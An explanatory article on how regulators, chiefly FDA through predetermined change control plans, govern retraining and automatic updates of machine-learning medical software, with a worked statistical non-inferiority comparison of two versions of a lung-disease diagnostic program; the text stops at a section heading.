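# Automated validation of machine-learning updates to medical software: can a device check its own new version before deployment?

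## How is medical software that learns from data approved and changed?

Some medical software uses machine learning. It applies a model, which is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples from past patients, rather than rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such software to pick out possible strokes on CT scans, to look for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A maker can refit the model whenever new examples come in, but a regulator may need months to review the result. One way to avoid this delay is for the regulator to approve a testing procedure in advance, so that a new version can go to patients once it passes. Software could carry out some or all of that procedure automatically. Whether it should depends on statistics, clinical judgement and law, and the legal question starts with what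 counts as a medical device.

### Which software is a medical device, and how it reaches the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, whether it runs inside a scanner or as an app on a phone. A program that looks for fractures on X-rays is therefore a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of software that Congress has excluded: software for hospital administration (such as booking X-ray appointments), for general wellness, for keeping patient records and for storing or displaying data, along with some tools whose advice a clinician can independently check.

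FDA's public list of authorised AI devices goes back to 1995. It had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The trade publication MedTech Dive counted a record 331 authorisations in 2025. Most of the devices are in radiology.

FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and there are three main routes to market:

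- **510(k):** the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, the "predicate", and FDA usually decides within 90 days, according to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*.
- **De Novo:** this route, which FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* sets out, is for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk that have no predicate, and a device that gets through can serve as a predicate for later ones.
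- **Premarket approval (PMA):** class III devices, such as those that sustain life, generally need this, the most stringent type of application in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*.

Most AI devices have come through the 510(k).

Authorisation covers the device as FDA reviewed it. If the maker of a cleared device later changes it, the maker must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the maker needs a new 510(k) before shipping the change. A device with premarket approval needs a supplementary application instead. Retraining tends to require a new submission. In its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, FDA expected many changes to such software to involve retraining on new data or a new model design, both of which would be subject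 to review under its existing guidance.

These rules grew up around hardware. They assume, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, that a device "will remain largely unchanged during its use". That assumption has something to recommend it: everyone knows which product the regulator examined, and tracing a fault is simple. The cost is speed. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, put a full reassessment at many months in general. They regard this as a minor problem for a model that its maker retrains occasionally and a major one for a model that learns in something close to real time. (The group included staff of Ada Health, a company with an interest in faster updates.)

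### Locked models and changing ones

A learning algorithm is a procedure that a computer runs on data, and the model is its output, separate from the code around it. Running the same procedure on different data produces a different model, even if no programmer has changed the code. Ordinary software testing cannot show that the model works because, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, perfectly written software can still contain a model that fails.

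A *locked* model always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. In 2019, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb gave two examples (Zagoudis, 2019): IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, and Viz.AI's Contact application, which looks for signs of stroke on CT scans. Only the manufacturers could modify these products, and they had to check each modification manually. A manufacturer can still train, test and ship a replacement for a locked model, and the replacement is also locked.

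A *continually learning* model, also called adaptive, has a defined process for changing its own behaviour after it goes on sale, so the same scan might get different answers in March and June. FDA's 2019 paper divides this process into two stages, learning and update. In the learning stage, the system works out how to change, for instance from new cases in its training database. In the update stage, the new version goes into use. Any check on the new version has to happen between these stages.

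Makers have several reasons to retrain:

- More cases usually become available after launch, including cases of the kinds the model handles badly.
- Hospitals buy equipment. A model that learned from one manufacturer's CT scanners may need work before it can read images from another's.
- A hospital's patients may differ from the patients in the training data, and a maker may want to tune the model to them.
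- Performance can decay. FDA's glossary of AI terms uses "data drift" for a change over time in the data that reach a model in use, and gives as causes shifts in patient demographics, in disease trends and in how clinics collect data.

Updates might have helped the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool in hundreds of American hospitals. Its developers built and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers later found that it was poor at identifying the onset of sepsis. Its performance may have declined over time, or it may have been weak from the start outside the health systems where it was developed. Telling these explanations apart, or fixing either problem, requires collecting results from current patients. Gilbert and colleagues argue that periodic updates based on such monitoring would make a tool of this kind much safer.

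### Training, tuning and test data

Developers divide their cases into three groups. The algorithm builds the model from the *training data*. Developers use the *tuning data* to compare a few trained models, for example ones with different network designs or settings, and pick the best. They keep the *test data*, or test set, out of both steps and use them only to measure how well the chosen model performs.

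The separation matters because a model can learn quirks of its training patients along with the real signs of disease, and then score well on those patients but badly on new ones. Scores on the tuning data are also too high, though by less, because the developers chose the version of the model that did well on those data. FDA's 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, also recommends that test cases generally come from multiple sites that did not supply training or tuning cases.

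Machine-learning engineers often call the tuning step "validation". FDA does not, because in device regulation the word means producing objective evidence that the device meets the requirements of its intended use. The two meanings are regularly confused. When an engineer reports that a model "did well in validation", a regulator will expect evidence from cases that played no part in building the model, but the engineer may mean only that it beat a few rival models on the tuning cases.

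To score a model on the test set, someone also has to know the right answers. The *reference standard* is the best available method of establishing them. Take an invented program that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays, and let the reference standard be the majority view of three specialist radiologists. The program reads the X-rays of 100 patients:

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
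| Program flags the X-ray | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Program clears the X-ray | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the program flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the program clears, here 68 of 80, or 85%.

Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. Programs like this typically compute a score for each image and flag those above some threshold, so a lower threshold catches more fractures but raises more false alarms. A new version that flagged 19 of the 20 fractures but cleared only 60 of the 80 healthy wrists would have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. It would find one more fracture but raise eight more false alarms, and whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the patients next. The results in the table also depend on the three radiologists'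 judgment. If they miss a hairline crack that the program flags, the program's correct answer is counted as an error.

### The 2019 proposal: approve the procedure

FDA's discussion paper proposed that a maker could avoid repeated review by submitting a plan for later changes along with the device. One part of the plan, the "pre-specifications", would state what the maker intends to change, defining a region of permitted versions around the original. The other, the "algorithm change protocol", would describe where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests and performance targets a new version must meet, and how the update will reach users. FDA would review the plan once. After that, the maker could release any version that stayed within the plan, keeping records and reporting periodically to the agency. The agency had already tried reviewing such plans for several genetic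 sequencing tests.

The paper illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including an intensive care alarm that sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for this alarm allows its maker to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity does not fall. In one scenario, the maker retrains the alarm, tests it on a separate set of cases and finds fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. The maker then updates the label, informs users and ships the new version without going back to FDA. In a second scenario, the retrained alarm can predict instability 15 minutes before it starts. The maker cannot market this ability under the same plan, because the plan's tests only assess how well the alarm detects instability that is already present.

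Gilbert and colleagues considered this at most a small paradigm shift. The regulator still decides which changes are acceptable, but does so before anyone has seen the new version. They thought the approach would keep patients safe if the regulator stayed closely enough involved in monitoring how devices performed in use. The approach is also limited because a plan can cover only the changes its writers thought of, as the alarm example shows.

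FDA issued the paper for discussion only and noted that it might need new powers to carry out the idea. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The whole document is now called the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, and the part that sets methods and acceptance criteria is called the modification protocol.

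### Test, decision and release

Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a presentation for FDA, told makers to state in a plan of this kind whether they will implement each change manually or automatically. In its 2024 guidance, FDA calls a change automatic, or "continuous learning", if software implements it, and manual if it involves steps that require human input, action, review or decision-making. By that definition, a change is manual whether the maker's staff run every test by hand or software does everything except provide one required signature.

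It is more useful to distinguish three steps that could be automated: running the test, deciding whether the result is good enough, and installing the new version. The international regulators' draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (IMDRF, 2026) already lists validation and deployment as separate steps of a device's life, and the decision comes between them.

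Suppose 40 hospitals use the wrist-fracture program, and its PCCP allows retraining on new X-rays. The version the hospitals use is the *released version*, and the retrained one is the *candidate version*. The modification protocol requires the candidate to have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85% overall, and a sensitivity of at least 87% on images from each make of X-ray machine.

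The maker automates the test with a script. When retraining finishes, the script starts on its own, runs both versions on 2,000 test X-rays, compares their answers with the reference standard, calculates the performance figures and writes a report. Nobody can quietly leave out an awkward case. People still make the important choices, but they do so beforehand, when they pick the test cases, the reference standard and the thresholds.

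The maker leaves the decision to a radiologist, a statistician and a quality manager. The report they read shows 92% sensitivity overall, at least 88% on every make of machine, and 87% specificity. The candidate version has met every criterion. The radiologist then opens the X-rays it got wrong and sees that many of the fractures it missed are in the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb that can fail to heal if a fracture goes untreated. The released version had caught most of these fractures. The protocol has no criterion for individual bones, so software applying it would have passed the candidate version, but the three reviewers hold it back.

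People also handle the release. When a later candidate version satisfies the reviewers, an engineer installs it at two hospitals, monitors it for a week and then installs it at the other 38, with a notice to users about what has changed.

The maker could have divided the work between software and people differently. Software might issue the pass or fail while an engineer still chose when to install the update, or the reviewers might sign off and leave a server to update all 40 hospitals overnight. An *automatic check* tests a candidate version against fixed rules and issues a decision, but does not release the version. An *automatic modification* also includes the release, so no person is involved between retraining and use on patients. In practice, an automated test can be hard to distinguish from an automated decision, because a report that prints "all criteria met" already looks like a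 decision. The decision is still the reviewer's only if the reviewer has the authority, time and information to overrule the report.

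## Which updates may go out without a new clearance, and may the process be automatic?

The maker of the wrist-fracture program can ship a retrained version without going back to FDA only because section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, allows it. A maker needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to a premarket approval for a change that is consistent with a PCCP FDA has already cleared or approved. FDA may require the plan to contain performance requirements, labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as the plan intended.

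In a webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA's Jessica Paulsen pointed out that Section 515C applies to every type of device, not only those that use AI, and that plans are optional. A maker can still submit each significant change separately. The section names only the 510(k) and premarket approval routes. For De Novo devices, FDA therefore relies on its general De Novo powers and expects to write any requirements for the plan into the rules for the new device type.

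Congress also kept unreviewed changes from becoming the basis for clearing other products. If a competitor names the first fracture program as the predicate for its own, the competitor must compare its product with the version FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

FDA explains how it applies the section to AI in its guidance on PCCPs, which it issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and "should" indicates a recommendation. The FDA Group (2025) reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy from the second version. In the December version, for example, FDA had described the guidance as consistent with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The core of the policy stayed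 the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance as covering the same three routes to market, and StarFish Medical, a device development company, gives its scope as any AI function that a manufacturer intends to modify over time.

### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and the reason for it. For the wrist-fracture program, the list might have two entries: retraining on new X-rays to reduce false alarms, and accepting images from two more makes of X-ray machine. FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only changes the maker can test. The maker should also give the expected frequency of updates, which could range from less than once a year to continuous.

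The modification protocol is usually the longest part, because it has to cover four subjects for every change on the list:

- **Data management:** where new cases will come from, how the maker will establish the reference standard, and how it will keep the test set away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change, and what sets off retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or an observed drift in the data.
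- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker should compare the candidate version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them about it, and how the maker will monitor it afterwards.

The protocol should also commit the maker to recording any failure it cannot resolve and to withholding the version that failed. However, the maker may rerun the test if an analysis shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to what the plan covers. This is reasonable when, for example, a batch of image files was corrupted. But someone has to judge the cause, and a maker too ready to blame the files could keep testing until a weak version passed.

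The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks. For each change, the maker compares the device with only that change to the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect each other and what their combined effect is. The two changes to the fracture program could easily interact. Retraining might cut false alarms on images from the old machines by teaching the model to ignore a faint line that is often a fracture on images from the new machines. Each change could pass its own test even though the device with both changes misses fractures.

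FDA reviews the plan along with the device and can ask for revisions. If FDA and the maker cannot resolve problems with the plan, the maker can withdraw the plan and FDA can still authorise the device. FDA must deny approval of a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's manufacturing controls do not conform to the quality rules, and it may sometimes withhold clearance of a plan in a 510(k) for similar reasons.

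### Which changes qualify

Plans are only for changes significant enough to need FDA's review. If a change would not have needed a new submission, the maker documents it under its quality system, the procedures by which it controls design and production. The guidance lists three types of change that may be suitable for a plan: better performance from retraining on the same kind of input, new sources of input such as another model of scanner, and certain changes in use, such as tuning the software for a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

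By law, an update released without a new clearance cannot change the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose. FDA also wants a plan to stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients, with a few exceptions such as use alongside an additional device. The agency believes it would have difficulty judging most changes to the indications in advance. For instance, the wrist-fracture program's test set might consist of adults' X-rays. Children's bones have growth plates, which can look like fractures, so a sensitivity of 92% in adults would be little evidence of how well the program works in children. Approving the adult test in advance would therefore not help a regulator judge the new use.

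An appendix to the guidance applies these limits to six hypothetical devices. Four of them show where the boundary falls:

| Device | The plan covers | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Images from a thermal camera; a version for patients to use themselves |
| Feeding tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |
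| Aid for taking shoulder ultrasound images | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Imaging system for finding possible cancers | Faster detection, with sensitivity and specificity kept above set levels | Patients outside the intended population; a different dose of the imaging drug |

In the feeding tube case, the model for detecting a collapsed lung has the same sensitivity and specificity as the model for checking the tube, but it falls outside the plan because it answers a different medical question. In the ultrasound case, the device is already meant for children, and the maker only wants to update the label to reflect better results in some of them. FDA still requires a new submission because the plan did not mention this change. An update can therefore go out without a new submission only if it stays within the intended use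 and is listed in the plan.

### A worked example: ventilator settings

Another device in the appendix recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then programs. When FDA authorised the device, its maker lacked enough data on patients with a particular condition. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model for these patients and to optimise it for individual sites.

The retrained model must reduce the variability in tidal volume (the air moved in one breath) and minute volume (the air moved in a minute) to within ±x% of the specified range. FDA leaves x blank because the device is hypothetical, but a real plan should give specific numbers wherever possible.

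In the first scenario, the maker collects new data from patients with the condition, retrains the model and tests it. The maker has to check not only whether air volumes are steadier but also how the recommendations compare with what happened to patients, including harm from wrong settings, using limits that the protocol set beforehand. The new version meets those limits, so the maker updates the label to explain how the model takes local conditions into account, installs the version only at the intended sites and files the records. The maker does not need to submit anything to FDA.

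In the second scenario, the maker wants to make the same change but has to replace the reference standard named in the protocol. It now needs a new submission, even if the results are excellent. A score measures agreement with a reference standard, so an acceptance criterion written for one standard may be too easy or too hard to meet under another. In the wrist-fracture case, replacing the majority view of three specialists with the opinion of one general radiologist could raise the program's measured sensitivity simply because the general radiologist misses the same hairline cracks as the program.

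An automated script that only compares scores with thresholds would pass the second ventilator model if its scores were high enough. To catch the problem, the script would also need to verify where the correct answers came from.

### When a change departs from the plan

Before each release, the maker must check that the change is on the plan's list and was carried out by the methods, and to the standards, in the protocol. If both conditions are met, the maker can release the new version and document it. Otherwise, the maker has to assess the change under the ordinary rules. FDA thinks a new submission is likely to be needed when a listed change was not carried out as the protocol requires, since changes belong on the list only if they would generally have needed a submission without the plan.

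If a maker ships a change that departs from the plan without authorisation, FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for products that may not be sold, and it can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker that believes its departure is trivial should talk to the agency first. A maker may leave a planned change unmade, or submit it for review instead.

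The plan is also hard to alter. A maker that finds its sensitivity threshold too strict cannot simply lower it, because FDA expects most changes to a plan to need authorisation. FDA also explained in the webinar that a plan is tied to the version of the device it was authorised with. If the maker significantly changes the device in some other way, it has to establish the plan again as part of the new submission.

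### What FDA has said about automatic modifications

In its December 2024 guidance, FDA calls automatic modifications "an evolving area" and commits only to considering plans that include them. It notes that devices with such modifications have "an additional degree of complexity". When considering a plan, it will weigh the benefits and risks of the device, the particular changes, and its experience reviewing such plans. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates, and recommends discussing them with the agency before submission.

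FDA neither forbids automatic modifications nor approves them in principle. It has not published a list of devices or changes for which it would accept them, or specified what additional tests would be sufficient. In all six of the appendix's examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change, and none describes software that deploys its own new version.

The agency's definitions also leave the meaning of "automatic" unclear. One required human step makes a change manual, so a new version that three specialists approve and a server installs overnight at 40 hospitals is manual. Yet FDA also suggests that makers consider whether an update will install "automatically when the device is not being used", which describes that same overnight installation. A maker that writes only "automatic" in its plan could mean that nobody reviews the new version or merely that nobody has to visit the hospital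 to install it. The plan would be clearer if it stated who or what tests the new version, decides whether to release it and carries out the release.

Automating only the test raises fewer difficulties. FDA asks whether software will check data quality and whether any methods for establishing the reference standard will be automated. It wants the maker to explain these arrangements, but does not treat automation as a reason to exclude a change. If the acceptance criteria are fixed in advance, software can also decide whether an update passes, because it can compare a score with a threshold as well as a person can.

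The quality rules are another obstacle to removing people altogether. The guidance cites a requirement that manufacturers review and approve changes to a device's design. A responsible employee can review and approve a manual update when the test report arrives, but for an automatic update the manufacturer would have to argue that it approved a whole range of future versions when it approved the procedure. PCCPs in general rely on this reasoning, but the guidance does not settle whether it also satisfies the review requirement.

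### Different versions for different hospitals

Most software updates give every customer the same version, which FDA calls a global change. A local change differs between hospitals or even individual patients, as with the ventilator model. The guidance allows makers to propose both kinds, but the plan for a local change should identify the local factors that justify it. The label should describe the version each site is using, and the maker may need to monitor local updates differently.

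Local versions can suit a hospital's patients better, but they are harder to test. The maker of the wrist-fracture software had 2,000 test X-rays for one version used at 40 hospitals. If it tuned a separate version for each hospital and divided the X-rays evenly, it would have 50 to test each version. If a fifth of those showed fractures, each version's sensitivity would be estimated from only ten cases, and one missed fracture would lower the estimate by ten percentage points. The maker would need far more cases, or a good argument for using evidence from other hospitals.

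In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), IMDRF, the forum where national device regulators coordinate their rules, says that a maker may make both global and local changes to the same product but needs to consider how they interact. If the fracture program's maker sends out a new global model, for example, it must decide whether each hospital's tuning carries over and whether the earlier test of that tuning still applies. The forum warns that some jurisdictions may not allow local changes.

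### Does any authorised device update itself?

When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked". Plans have since become part of ordinary clearances, and FDA's public record of a 510(k) now has a line showing whether the agency authorised one. An authorised plan does not make a device self-updating, though news reports sometimes confuse the two.

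On 29 August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* reported that a new plan would let GE HealthCare "deploy future AI model updates automatically". The product, MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, outlines tumours and healthy organs on scans so that clinicians can plan radiation therapy. FDA had already cleared it on 27 March, according to 510k Database, an independent site that draws on the agency's records.

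GE's announcement does not support the description. In its press release of 4 June, GE HealthCare (2026) called the plan "a framework for introducing future model updates and enhancements" and said it would be able to "iterate more quickly". The word "automatically" in the release refers to the outlining, which the software can start on a scan without waiting for a user. In its clearance letter, reproduced on Innolitics' *Contour ProtégéAI+* page, FDA confirms that it reviewed and cleared the plan and explains that a change consistent with the plan does not require a new premarket notification. GE therefore does not have to send each planned update to FDA, but this does not establish that software will test, approve or install the updates without GE's staff.

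The news report also exaggerated the delay that the plan removes, calling it a "typical multi-year regulatory lag". FDA's record shows that the agency received the application for an earlier version of the same product, which had no plan, on 7 January 2025 and cleared it 27 days later. The 2026 version, which included a plan, took 179 days. It is unclear how much of the extra time was due to the plan, since the newer submission also included new models and went through a different type of 510(k) review. But the longer review fits IMDRF's warning that plans make the first submission more complex for both sides. GE will save time overall only if it makes enough updates under the plan.

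GE expects the plan to help it add models for more body parts and types of scan. This is more ambitious than retraining an existing model on additional patients, so the description of modifications is particularly important. GE can release a model for a new organ without another clearance only if the model is among the changes FDA reviewed and passes the tests FDA agreed to.

### Rules outside the United States

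FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on the outline of such plans before FDA completed its guidance. Their joint *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) has five principles. A plan should be limited to specific changes within the original intended use, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent to users, and it should take account of the product's whole life, from design through use. The principles do not distinguish between automatic and manual changes, but they call for ways to detect a change that fails its performance criteria, and to stop or reverse it.

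The IMDRF document, listed as published on 6 August 2026, extends the five principles from machine learning to all medical device software. It describes the same three parts as FDA, though it calls the modification protocol a "change plan". Like FDA, IMDRF asks makers to specify whether each change will be automatic, manual or a combination. Its definition of "manual" is broader than FDA's in that it expressly includes steps by users, hospitals and patients. An update could therefore count as manual because a nurse has to press "install", even if nobody with the relevant expertise had looked at the new version.

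Neither document creates a legal right to use a plan. IMDRF acknowledges that some jurisdictions may not accept plans, and that those which do may disagree about which changes need authorisation. A plan written for the United States could include some changes that another regulator would allow without authorisation and others that it would not allow under any plan. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (September 2026) noted that Australia's regulator had issued draft guidance, and that FDA's guidance on plans for devices without AI was still a draft.

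The European Union's AI Act has an explicit rule for software that learns in use, though medical devices also fall under a separate 2017 regulation. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements, whenever a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Section 515C, the American provision, follows similar reasoning but covers planned changes to any device. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The version adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as their starting date.

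The device regulation has no matching exception. For most AI software, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices, and must generally submit substantial changes to that body. Meeting the conditions of Article 43(4) would not remove this obligation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation that would also move medical devices into the part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements, including Article 43(4), do not apply directly. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree to it. Under the 2017 regulation, a maker that can ship a retrained model to American hospitals under its PCCP may still have to submit the same model to a notified body in Europe.

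## What does it take to show that a new version is no worse than the old one?

In the ventilator example, FDA left the acceptance limit as a placeholder, x. IMVARIA has published the numbers from testing an update under the authorised plan for Fibresolve, its program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease.

Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans from people with suspected interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 conditions, many of which scar the lungs. It looks for one of them, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring with no known cause. When a scan leaves doctors unsure, they may have to remove a piece of lung to examine it, and some patients die from the operation. Fibresolve returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

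FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its summary of the 2024 authorisation, explains how both kinds of error can do harm. If the software wrongly flags a patient, they might go without a medicine that would cure the disease they really have. A patient it misses might get a late diagnosis or an unnecessary biopsy.

### The change

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares version 2 of Fibresolve with version 1. The paper describes the PCCP as part of the 2024 authorisation, but FDA cleared it on 7 November 2025, in a separate 510(k) that added the plan to the existing device. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the CT scan. In each case, IMVARIA must compare the new version with the prior one, using the statistical standards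 of the original authorisation.

Version 1 analyses only the CT scan, using a convolutional neural network, a model that builds its answer from small regions of an image. Version 2 keeps that network and adds a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and weighs how each patch relates to all the others. The transformer also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. IMVARIA trained the transformer on the same group of patients as version 1, and the software combines the two models' outputs into one answer. If the patient's age, sex or forced vital capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

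Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call this a single modification, although it falls under two of the plan's three headings. They test the transformer and the extra inputs together, so the test cannot show how much of any improvement came from each.

Version 1 was the version in clinical use in *Clinical Utility of an FDA-Authorized Artificial Intelligence Imaging Platform*, a study of American centres that ran until June 2026. It is therefore the released version in the comparison, and version 2 is the candidate.

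### The test set, the floors and the margin

The test set was the PUFAIR cohort of 300 patients from two American centres, 83 with IPF and 217 without. Ahmad, Mooney and colleagues (2024) had assembled it to test version 1 in *A Machine Learning System to Indicate Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Non-Invasively*. The reference standard was the diagnosis a group of specialists reached after discussing each case, with surgical tissue available for 284 of the 300.

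Version 2 had to clear two fixed floors, with sensitivity significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80%. It also had to stay within a margin of version 1, so neither figure could be worse by 10 percentage points or more. Without the margin, an update could lose most of a good version's advantage and still pass. The floors set a fixed lower limit in case losses accumulate over several updates.

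Ahmad and colleagues took the 80% floor from published studies of how well specialist teams do with the scans, tissue and clinical history. For sensitivity, they compared the software with a panel of five experts who had not seen the biopsy results, rather than using a 30% floor. The panel followed strict guidelines, so it found only 13% of the IPF patients but correctly cleared 96% of the others.

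FDA objected to this design. Version 1 had to be no worse than the panel on sensitivity, where the panel was weak, but on specificity, where the panel was strong, it only had to exceed a fixed 80%. The agency authorised the device anyway because it saw a "small probable benefit", but required a further study after launch. The 80% floor in the update's test comes from the design that FDA criticised.

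### The results in patients

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF flagged, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without IPF cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| All patients flagged, of 300 | 63 | 63 | 0 |

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report the percentages and intervals, and the patient counts can be calculated from them. "Cleared" means only that the software answered "Inconclusive", because the label warns doctors not to use Fibresolve to rule out IPF.

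Version 2 found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. It passed both floors because the 95% intervals for its sensitivity and specificity start at 34.4% and 83.0%.

### Testing for "no worse"

An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions are equally good and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they do not, the versions may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart. A comparison on five patients would almost never find a significant difference, even if one version were much worse.

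A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the candidate is worse by at least the margin, written Δ. The candidate passes only if the data contradict this. If *D* is the candidate's true sensitivity minus the released version's, the two hypotheses are:

- *H*₀ (unacceptably worse): *D* ≤ −Δ
- *H*₁ (non-inferior): *D* > −Δ

An update must also pass the same test for specificity, so a gain in one measure cannot make up for too large a loss in the other.

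The comparison is *paired* because both versions read the same scans. Patients on whom the versions agree add nothing to the difference between them, so the calculation needs only three numbers. Let *n* be the number of patients with the disease, *b* the number whom only the candidate finds, and *c* the number whom only the released version finds. Then:

*d* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

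*Z* = (*d* + Δ) / SE

Here *d* is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, a measure of how far *d* might be from the true difference by chance. The candidate passes if *Z* is above 1.645, so a version that is worse by the full margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

The published figures are enough to work out *b* and *c* for Fibresolve. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients, or 290 of 300, and so disagreed on ten. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have been right in eight of the ten disagreements and version 1 in two. Those two patients must be one from each group, because both intervals in the table extend below zero. With the method the researchers used, that can happen only if version 1 was right and version 2 wrong about at least one patient in the group.

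| | Only version 2 right | Only version 1 right |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF | 4 | 1 |
| Patients without IPF | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

For sensitivity, *d* is (4 − 1)/83, or 0.036, and the standard error is 0.0267. *Z* is therefore (0.036 + 0.10)/0.0267, or about 5.1, far above 1.645.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues used a bootstrap instead of this formula. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this 3,000 times to see how much the result varies. The interval for sensitivity starts at −1.2 points, well above −10, and the interval for specificity starts at −0.5. Version 2 passed on both, with p-values below 0.001.

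The new version would also have passed a stricter test. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft written for drug trials, requires the whole 95% interval to lie above −Δ, which limits the risk of a false pass to 2.5%. The Fibresolve protocol allowed a 5% risk.

In small test sets, simple formulas like the one above can pass too many bad versions. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, calculated the error rates of a more careful formula of this kind. With 50 people in each group, margins of 5 points, and a new test exactly 5 points worse on both sensitivity and specificity, the formula gave a false pass 8.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 20 people in each group, the rate was 12.9%. They recommend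 an exact method, which works through every possible result instead of approximating. This matters less for version 2, which passed easily, than for a version close to the limit.

### Is version 2 better?

The researchers also report a p-value of 1.00 from a McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. The test compared how often each version flagged a patient, not how often it was right, so the result doesn't show that the versions were equally accurate. Each version flagged 63 people, including five whom the other did not flag, so the test found no difference.

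For correctness, the same test compares eight disagreements with two. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 0.11. This figure is calculated from the published data and does not appear in the paper. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider this exact version of the test too conservative in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, and prefer a variant called mid-p, which gives about 0.065. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

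The data therefore support the claim that version 2 is not worse by 10 points, but they do not show that it is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant.

### What a margin of 10 points permits

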